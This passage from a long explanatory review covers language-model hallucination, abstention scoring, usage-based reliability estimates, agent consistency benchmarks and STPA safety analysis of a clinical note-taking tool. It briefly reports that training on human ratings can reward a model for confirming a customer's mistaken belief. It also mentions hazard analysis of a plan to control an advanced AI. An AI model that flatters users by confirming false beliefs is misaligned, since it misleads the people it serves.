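This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints this as 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one that is 70% likely to be right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9 points, and at *t* = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

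Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users, which makes it hard to set for a general benchmark. A builder whose product has one defined job can set it more easily. Suppose the phone company estimates that a wrong refund deadline costs it $30 in complaints and credits, and that passing the question to an employee costs $6. If *p* is the probability that the assistant's answer is correct, answering is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × 30 is less than 6, so the assistant should answer only above 80% confidence. The builder could write that threshold into the system prompt, but it would help only if the model's answers followed it.

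The journal version reports an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four leading models of late 2025. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. Each share of wrong answers below is the model's accuracy minus its score when each wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
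|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, even though it removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for mistakes, the check raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. When the questions stated that mistakes carried no penalty, the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. It also raised all four scores, but only slightly.

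The results at higher penalties are less encouraging for the theory. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling these models the penalty for a mistake did not make them cautious enough. Training under the new scoring might, but the experiment did not train any models. Any builder could also add the check, which takes three calls to the model instead of one. So the experiment supports abstention more clearly than the idea that the remedy has to come from training.

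### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no model can be free of hallucination. One of their proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "true" answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model at the same position in the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which Turing showed no algorithm can solve for every program. They also argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts.

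These proofs establish less than the word "inevitable" suggests. The listing proof defines the truth as whatever contradicts the models, and this need not concern anything a user would ask. "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination there, because it differs from the answer defined as true. A companion theorem extends the result to infinitely many questions, but its printed proof needs repair because the numbering rule pairs each model with only one question. The halting proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time. Mohsin and colleagues reply that users do ask related questions, such as whether a loop in their code will end. That is a fair point about coding assistants, but an assistant that can tell whether most loops end, and says so when it can't, has not hallucinated.

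Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless, so the practical question is how many correct answers a system gives up to avoid each wrong one. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions with the check than without it.

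The statistical theorems prove that a calibrated base model will make errors about facts it cannot learn. A model that never errs on such facts must have a large δ, meaning it is poorly calibrated, and post-training can increase δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, and less so afterwards. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain.

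Post-training can also introduce falsehoods. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. Training on those ratings can reward a model for confirming, for example, a customer's mistaken belief about refunds. Penalties for wrong answers on factual tests might not correct this, because test questions seldom include the user's opinion.

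The proofs of inevitability also cover every possible question, whereas a billing assistant can refuse anything that isn't about billing. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that no finite set of remedies covers every failure in an unlimited domain, so they claim that the recurring failures form a short list only within a single deployment. They treat reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction and from several as different deployments, so a tool shown to work in the first would need new evidence for the second.

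### Knowing when to abstain

Abstention depends on a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models gave reasonably calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Measurements from 2026 are more mixed.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports tests in which models chose between two candidates and answered separate questions that checked whether they knew the relevant fact about each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right, it still chose wrongly in 2.62% of cases, or 18.99% with less reasoning effort. When it got only one fact right, the rates were 27.72% and 39.88%. Missing knowledge is clearly a large part of the problem, as the statistical account would predict, but the model also makes some errors when it knows both facts, and extra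 reasoning removes many of these.

In the same tests, the models' stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Wrong answers usually came with lower confidence, but it was often still high. For one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly identical for right and wrong answers, so no confidence threshold would have caught many of the mistakes without also discarding many correct answers.

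Confidence has worked better in at least one narrow job, marking students' work. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) examines how to accept a model's confident grades and send the doubtful ones to a person. In all six conditions tested, asking the model how confident it was gave better calibrated scores than methods based on repeated sampling. The scores still clustered near the top of the scale, so the threshold for accepting a grade has to suit the particular model. A builder who set it at 75% might send hardly any grades for review.

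A system that is unsure of a full answer can give a less detailed one. If it doesn't know Kalai's exact birthday, "in autumn" would be true and of some use. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) presents a way to train models to give only as much detail as their knowledge supports. According to the paper, people may get vaguer answers, or none, about places and subjects that training text covers thinly. For a company with customers in many countries, the gain in reliability could come with worse service in some of them.

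### Errors about a supplied document

Most of this theory concerns facts that a model has to recall from training. In a specialised application, the more common worry is that the model will misread a document in its prompt, such as a refund policy or the record of a consultation. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because software can compare the answer with the source and discard it if they conflict. Software has no such source to check against when the model is asked for a birthday that was not in its training data.

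The version of the theorem with prompts formally covers this case, since the document is part of the prompt. But its bound on generation errors depends on the classification error, *C*. If a model can classify "60 days" as wrong when the policy allows 30, then *C* is close to zero and the theorem permits almost perfect answers. With prompts, the first correction term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors. For a yes-or-no question about the policy, with one valid answer and one error, that term is 1, which cancels the bound because 2*C* can barely exceed 1. A separate theorem covers questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, but it also depends on how well models of that type can recognise a valid answer.

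Misreading may still be common, and only measurements on real products, such as those for law and medicine, can show how common it is. Mohsin and colleagues give several reasons to expect it in long prompts. Training includes few very long texts, so models are trained little on the later positions in a long input. The attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of the input, also has to distinguish the relevant passage from more competing text as the input grows. These are weaknesses of present designs, and a builder can reduce their effect by sending shorter prompts.

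Retrieval reduces the need to recall rare facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. They also exclude errors caused by context missing from the prompt, as when a customer asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Letting the model abstain when it is unsure also doesn't help when a policy file is outdated. The model has good reason to be confident that its answer matches the document, so it would give last year's deadline even if it had to be 99% confident before answering.

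## The view that reliability depends on how the application is used

An assistant that gives last year's refund deadline fails only the customers who ask about refunds. A help desk that mostly answers questions about balances might use it for months without a complaint, while a returns department could find the fault on the first morning. Software reliability engineers have long treated reliability as a property of a program in a particular use. Zhao applies this to language models, arguing that a model's probability of failure is defined only for given users, tasks and conditions.

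Engineers who hold this view accept that a fault may lie in the model or in a document, but they argue that users' requests determine how often it causes a failure. A builder who tests a product on one mix of requests and sells it to people who send another can therefore badly misjudge its reliability, even if every test result was accurate.

### The probability of failure on demand

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the requests and conditions that an application meets in use. For a support desk, it might show that 8% of requests concern refund deadlines. Engineers combine the profile with the application's behaviour to get the probability of failure on demand (PFD), a measure they also use for systems that act only when called upon, such as the protection software in nuclear power stations:

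PFD = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is one possible request, and the sum runs over all of them. The operational profile gives *P*(*x*), the probability that the next request is *x*. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the application fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. In the safety standard IEC 61508, only dangerous failures count, but the assessor of a support desk has to decide which failures count.

The 0-or-1 indicator is only suitable when a request always gets the same result. If the model's output involves chance, *F*(*x*) becomes the probability of failure on that request. Nobody can list every question a customer might ask, so assessors group requests into types and use a failure rate for each type.

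Suppose two support desks use the same assistant. One serves households, and the other serves business travellers.

| Type of request | Failure rate | Share at household desk | Share at travel desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a bill | 0.2% | 90% | 40% |
| Refund deadlines | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Disputed roaming charges | 10% | 2% | 30% |

The household desk's failure rate is 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.54%. The same calculation for the travel desk gives 3.68%. If each desk handled 1,000 requests a day, the household desk would have about 5 failures a day and the travel desk about 37, although the software is identical.

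Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues did a similar calculation with real test scores in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o got 90.9% on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages and 55.2% on a school reading test. If nine in ten requests resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, its weighted average is 87% correct. Reversing those proportions lowers the average to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so the same change lowers its average only from 89% to 85%.

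The researchers chose these mixes rather than measuring them from real use. GPT-4o's low score is also odd, because the smaller GPT-4o mini got 82.0% on the same reading test and another passage of the paper ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini on that test. If the score is wrong, the principle still holds, but the size of the effect would change.

Grouping questions by type can also hide differences in wording. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A builder who tests one tidy version of each question may learn little about how the assistant handles the versions customers write.

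### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers who want to find faults pick hard, odd or suspicious requests, because each failure points to something that needs repair. To estimate reliability, they instead pick requests in the proportions in which users send them, including hundreds of routine ones. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving practice, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and reliability estimation to the driving test.

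The number of faults a tester finds is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao gives the example of Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

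These figures describe one installation. If a fault causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average in each installation, it will cause about one failure a year among 5,000 customers and about 1,000 a year among five million. A model supplier may therefore have good reason to repair a fault that no single builder would notice. Severity matters too, since a fault that appears once in decades may still injure somebody.

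Many public benchmarks are closer to fault-finding because their designers choose difficult tasks. If an application scores 60% on such a benchmark, the share of a support desk's customers who get wrong answers could be far lower than 40%, or higher if they ask about things the benchmark leaves out.

One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester corrects for how the requests were chosen. Suppose roaming disputes make up half the tests but only 2% of a desk's requests. The tester can study many failures on roaming disputes and then give the failure rate for those disputes a weight of 2% in the estimate. Reweighting can't correct for types of request that the tests left out.

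### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an assessor wants to show that the assistant fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If the probability of failure is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, this chance drops to 5% at about 3,000 trials. So 3,000 representative, independent trials without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence, meaning that an assistant that fails on at least 1 in 1,000 requests would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

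Stronger claims need proportionately more evidence. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a claim of below 1 in 1,000, a test plan needs about 3,000 trials if it allows no failures, or about 4,700 if it allows one.

When failures are more common, the assessor can estimate their rate directly, but still has to allow for sampling error. In Zhao's illustration, a company will accept a billing assistant only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept it yet. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but there is not enough evidence to show it.

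Trials are often not independent in practice. If the 3,000 trials are 300 different requests sent ten times each, and each request gets the same result every time, the assessor has only 300 trials' worth of evidence, enough to support a claim of "below 1 in 100". Less obvious links between trials have a similar effect. Test conversations may draw on the same retrieved documents or fall within the same outage, and an early answer in a conversation affects the later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use can make one task's outcome depend on the previous task. Adding a second model as a checker doesn't guarantee independence either, since different models can make the same mistakes.

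### Long tasks and repeated runs

Explaining a bill may take one step, but moving a customer to a new tariff may take an agent dozens. If each step has a 99% chance of success and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing 50 steps is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Requiring an 80% chance of success limits the task to 22 steps, while requiring only 50% allows about 69. This calculation underestimates the chance of success if the agent can notice and undo its mistakes, and overestimates it if later steps are harder, for example because the model has to read a growing record of its own work.

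An application with a high average success rate can also be unreliable when customers bring it the same task repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

That figure does not follow from a 90% average over many different tasks. The agent might have a 90% chance on each task, or it might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. In the second case, it succeeds eight times out of eight on 90% of tasks. A builder can do much more with the second agent, because the builder can have the tenth task sent to a person.

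Researchers distinguish such cases by running every task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If a task succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, its pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *m* runs. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

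### How consistently agents repeat a success

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop software and web browsers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems that users reported in real software. The last column of the table is the average success rate raised to the power of the number of runs. This is the share of tasks the agent would solve on every run if all tasks were equally hard for it and the runs were independent.

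| Model | Benchmark | Average success | Success in every run | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 70.2% | 61.2% (3 runs) | 35% |
| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 57.6% | 45.4% (3 runs) | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 50.8% | 35.7% (3 runs) | 13% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 49.1% (5 runs) | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 15.5% (5 runs) | 0.5% |

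All five agents repeat their successes less often than their averages suggest, but far more often than the simple calculation predicts. Much of their failure is concentrated in particular tasks, but on many others the result varies from run to run. Over ten runs, the GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of OSWorld tasks and every time on about 36%, so its results were mixed on roughly two tasks in five. A builder who tested each task once could not tell these tasks from the ones the agent completes reliably.

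Randomness in how a model chooses words explains only part of this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues reduced this randomness as far as the software allows, and scores still differed between runs. DeepSWE-preview's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the same simple tools. In a similar test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, two smaller models succeeded in all three runs more often without the randomness, and a third did so less often.

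Vague instructions also made the models less reliable. When the researchers rewrote the OSWorld tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers used the tasks' grading scripts to do this, which ordinary users would not have, so real users might gain less from clarifying their instructions. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's share to 55.7%.

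Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cover a longer period in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times on GAIA, which tests general research and file-handling skills, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

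Consistency remained low for all the models. An overall index, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well agents' confidence predicts success, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency, which helps a builder decide which tasks to exclude but is not reliability in the engineers' sense. The study used only one agent design for each benchmark, so a better design might be more consistent with the same model.

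### Changing use, disputed failures and updated models

Assessors can estimate a probability of failure only if they know how people will use the application. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability transfers directly to agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Without a fixed distribution of requests, assessors cannot calculate an average failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues still regard stated operating conditions as a goal for the field, and propose measuring agents' behaviour in the meantime.

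This objection is weaker against an application with one job. A phone company has years of records of what customers ask, though people may put different questions to software than to staff. Zhao proposes a dated profile that assessors update, with a range of plausible frequencies where they can't justify an exact figure. A cautious assessor can also do without the frequencies, because the overall failure rate is a weighted average and cannot exceed the rate for the worst type of request, which is 10% in the example of the two desks. That limit holds for any mix of the three types, but not if customers start asking about a fourth.

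It is still unknown whether such profiles predict failures in real deployments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used assumed mixes, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the proposed framework as a whole. Failure rates depend on use as a matter of arithmetic, but an assessment's usefulness also depends on how well the assessor can forecast that use.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Staff at one desk may be happy when the assistant hands a dispute to an employee, while staff at another count that as a failure because they bought the assistant to save employees' time. Human raters differ over things like tone, and language models used as judges can score longer answers or their own more highly. Fixed answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other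 24. Agents' accuracy improved significantly on this corrected set.

Zhao replies by separating the failure from the judgement about it. The assessor writes down in advance what counts as a failure and how severe each kind is, and experts check a sample of the verdicts to estimate how often the judges are wrong. If a judge misses a third of failures, for example, 3,000 trials with no recorded failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5 in 1,000. Agreement between judges is not enough to show that they are right, because they may share a bias. To guard against wishful assessment, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal, recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and keeping the separate measures apart instead of merging them into one score. These steps make the disagreement visible, but someone still has to choose whose definition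 of failure applies.

Updates are harder to deal with, because a test result applies only to the version the assessor tested. Changes to the builder's own prompt, documents or filters also create a new version. A company that needs 3,000 trials to support its claim can hardly repeat them after every change, and if the supplier updates the model without notice, the company won't know that it needs to repeat them.

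Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, with a list of changes that trigger a new one. Monitoring catches large regressions quickly. If experts check 100 conversations a day and the failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 4%, they will see about four failures a day instead of one every two days, and should notice within the week. But if the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they will see about one failure every five days instead of every ten. They may need months to tell that increase from chance, and the supplier may have updated the model again by then.

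## The view that accidents come from inadequate control of the whole system

A failure rate measures how often a system departs from what the assessor has defined as correct service. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that this measure misses many accidents. On her account, safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations, and a system can do harm even when every part works as its designers intended. Engineers cannot find these accidents in advance by testing each part separately, or explain them afterwards by looking for a broken part.

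### Accidents without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. The devices and the ferries all worked as designed, but the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

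The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The programmers had also set this part of the software to start running early to spread the processor's workload. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

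Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers can break the chain at any link, for instance by using thicker metal. They can also estimate the probability of each link and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this approach worked well for electromechanical machines. But the approach assumes that each part behaves the same in the system as it does alone, and that parts do not affect one another through feedback. Software and people often violate both assumptions.

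Some of this disagreement is about words. Avižienis and colleagues would say that the lander's software failed because its specification was faulty, whereas Leveson keeps "failure" for a part that departs from its specification. The approaches still differ in practice. An engineer looking for failures starts with the parts and asks how each could go wrong, but the lander's software could have passed every test of its written requirements. Leveson starts with the harm and asks what the whole system must never do.

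### Controllers, feedback and constraints

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes safety as a control problem. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), begins with safety constraints, which are limits on how the system may behave. In a chemical plant, one constraint might be that reactor pressure must never exceed a certain value.

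A controller is a person, program or organisation that keeps a process within such limits. It acts on the process, receives feedback about the result, and chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the current state of the process. In a person, this is usually called a mental model. Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong, as when the lander's model showed that the spacecraft was already on the ground.

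Dobbe's chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and lists four conditions for adequate control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how the process behaves. A person who works with an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

Managers control operators and regulators control companies, so an investigation can continue beyond the control room. Leveson separates the events of an accident from the conditions that led to them, such as a badly designed valve, and from systemic factors such as production pressure or complacency. In the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, alarms did not work and the control board gave operators inaccurate information. The refinery's culture also discouraged staff from reporting safety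 problems upwards. Leveson expects correcting systemic factors to help most, because the exact events of one accident seldom recur, but a culture like that can contribute to many different accidents.

### An analysis of a note-taking tool

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this model before an accident happens. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions and works out how each could occur.

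Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. Software transcribes the recording, and a general model drafts the note from the transcript. The clinician edits and signs the draft, and the record system files it for whoever treats the patient next.

The losses the hospital wants to avoid are injury to patients, exposure of private information and wasted staff time. The hazards below are states of the whole system, so they don't include model hallucination, which is one possible cause of the first hazard.

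- H1: The record omits or misstates something that matters to the patient's care.
- H2: Information is not yet in the record when staff need it.
- H3: The tool holds a recording of people who did not agree to it.

Reversing each hazard gives a first set of safety constraints. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints in the same way from eight hazards of advanced AI systems. Reversing H1 gives the constraint that the record must be complete and correct on everything that matters to the patient's care.

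The next step is to map the control structure. The hospital is at the top, since it decides who uses the tool, trains them and sets the length of appointments. It gets feedback from complaints, incident reports and audits. The supplier decides which version of the model runs, and the builder writes the model's instructions. Both depend on the hospital to tell them about errors. The clinician starts and stops the recording, edits the draft and signs it. Her feedback is the draft and her own memory. The model writes the draft from the transcript, which is its only information about the consultation. The record system determines what the next clinician sees.

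The clinician formally controls the model, because nothing enters the record without her signature. But if the hospital shortens appointments because the tool saves time, she may end up signing whatever appears on the screen. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) advise analysts to treat such roles as changeable. For example, an alert system that doctors must follow is in effect a controller, even if its makers call it decision support.

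Thomas (2013) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. The note-taking tool has examples of all four.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician does not correct a draft that leaves out a drug allergy | H1 |
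| Wrongly given | The clinician signs a draft that attributes the mother's heart condition to the patient | H1 |
| Mistimed | The clinician signs the note in the morning, after the night staff have treated the patient | H2 |
| Too short | The clinician stops the recording before the patient mentions a new symptom at the door | H1 |
| Too long | The clinician leaves the recording on while the next patient comes in | H3 |

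The analyst repeats this for every controller. For instance, the supplier might switch to a new version of the model before the hospital has checked it.

Loss scenarios then explain how an unsafe control action could occur and lead to harm. In the first scenario, the clinician forgets to ask about allergies. The model writes "no known allergies" anyway, a common phrase in clinical notes. The clinician has signed two hundred accurate drafts and has ninety seconds to check this one, so she signs it. A month later, another doctor prescribes penicillin to the patient, who is allergic to it.

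An investigation of the model alone would end with the hallucination. STPA also asks why the clinician believed the draft. Unsupported statements looked the same on the screen as supported ones, and nobody had ever told her about errors she had missed. These causes suggest several constraints:

- The tool must leave the allergy field blank unless the transcript mentions allergies.
- The tool must show the relevant passage of the transcript beside each statement about allergies or drugs.
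- The hospital must compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings and tell clinicians which errors they missed.

The last constraint has a cost, because the hospital would have to keep some recordings for longer, with more risk to patients' privacy.

In the second scenario, the clinician halves the dose of a blood-pressure drug from 10 mg to 5 mg and says so aloud. The draft records this correctly, with no hallucination, and she signs it. The record system stores the note as text, separately from the medication list, which changes only when somebody edits it. Before the hospital bought the tool, she typed her notes on the same screen as the list and updated both together. She now assumes that signing the note updates the list too. A colleague renews the prescription from the list at the old dose, and the patient faints and breaks a hip.

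The model's note was perfect, and a test that compared drafts with recordings would have given it full marks. The record system also met its specification. The clinician satisfied the first two of Dobbe's conditions, since she wanted the right dose on the list and could have put it there. But the screen did not show her the old dose, and she had the wrong idea of what her signature did. An investigator who followed the chain of events might conclude that she forgot to update the list and recommend more training. STPA suggests changing the system:

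- The record system must not accept a note whose doses differ from the medication list until the clinician has resolved the difference.
- Before the hospital changes how clinicians write notes, it must check which other parts of the record they used to update at the same time.

The first of these needs software that can find doses in written notes. If that software is another general model, it also belongs in the control structure and has its own unsafe control actions.

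### Applications to AI products

Researchers have applied the method to a few AI systems. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used it on products that generate images from text, and compared it with an older method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst asks how each part or step of a system could go wrong. The analyst then scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores to set its priority.

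The researchers interviewed eight people who worked on such products and held workshops with 15 artists. They applied both methods to the preparation of training data, the combination of the image model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the product. With both methods, they found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. With STPA, they also found hazards that arise between teams. The team responsible for ethical requirements might give them to the product team too late to build the filters, or the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images.

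Those findings are useful, and a test of the image model would not have produced them. But they give limited support to Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison so far, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more causes. In total, the picture study lists 47 possible failures from FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions from STPA. Neither list was meant to be complete, and the same person led both analyses, so the work on one may have influenced the other.

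The 2024 study by Rismani and colleagues covered a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis system is the most similar to the note-taking tool, because a clinician makes the final decision. One hazard was that the clinician misdiagnoses the patient, which can happen when an alert is imperfect and the clinician trusts it too much or misreads it. An audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could miss this hazard even if its results were acceptable. The researchers used the control structure to help trace the hazard to possible origins in the training data, the model or the clinician's understanding of the alert.

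The claim that an audit would miss this hazard rests on argument rather than testing, but it is convincing because an audit that never observes a clinician cannot detect misplaced trust. Still, an experienced nurse might name the same risk without drawing a diagram. The study's more distinctive finding is a group of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what an AI system does faster than its safeguards change. Analysts who use STPA on systems with fixed capabilities do not usually look for these scenarios, but a builder who rents a model from a supplier should expect them.

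Two other applications of STPA are further from everyday products. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published plan for controlling an advanced AI system and found causal factors that a less structured analysis might miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tools that now help engineers carry it out. It identifies hazards that can occur even when the model writes nothing false, such as an unlogged call to the model, two documents attributed to different versions of the model, and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved.

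Showing that the method prevents accidents is harder. Rismani and colleagues note that their 2023 analysis is difficult to validate because the hazards in it are predictions of events that have not happened, so they checked their results against published research. Even outside AI, the evidence is less settled than the 2018 handbook suggests, since Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning".

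### Dobbe's criticism of AI safety

The first of the seven lessons that Dobbe takes from Leveson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Another is that operators' errors are a product of their surroundings, so preventing them requires changing those surroundings. His examples include a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing its path. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck, so the system worked as designed. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the car must keep the driver engaged, and that its vision system must either detect such trucks or operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

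In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes the same argument against the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had appeared a week earlier. He mainly objects that the report mistakes the reliability of models for safety. The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its definition of a system includes models, filters and interfaces but leaves out users. By that standard, the patient's fainting would hardly count as a safety problem, because the tool's output was correct.

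Dobbe uses two examples to show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Reliable facial recognition can help people persecute a group. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

The weather example depends on those measurements. A clinician reading an old note about an allergy may have nothing to check it against, so the patient's safety then depends heavily on whether the model and the first clinician got it right. Reliability matters more where the rest of the system is less likely to catch an error. This is consistent with Dobbe's position, but a builder who read only the slogan might underestimate how much a better model could help.

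The charge also fits the report's definitions better than the report as a whole, which covers misuse and systemic risks too. Dobbe himself credits the report with recommending system safety, the discipline to which Leveson's work belongs, but complains that the executive summary omits this recommendation. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI research generally, finding that people routinely treat a model's benchmark scores as evidence that a whole system is safe.

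The report discusses serious harm from malfunctions that users did not intend. Dobbe replies that developers can foresee the harm once they know about a kind of malfunction, whereas ordinary users often cannot spot the malfunction. If the builder of the note-taking tool knows that drafts sometimes add "no known allergies", the builder is still responsible for that error even after warning users to check every draft.

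He concludes that no model can be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. A specialised application is easier to analyse for safety than a model on its own, because it has a known job, known users and particular harms to prevent. However, an open-ended model inside the application might still make that analysis fail.

### Effort, judgement and missing probabilities

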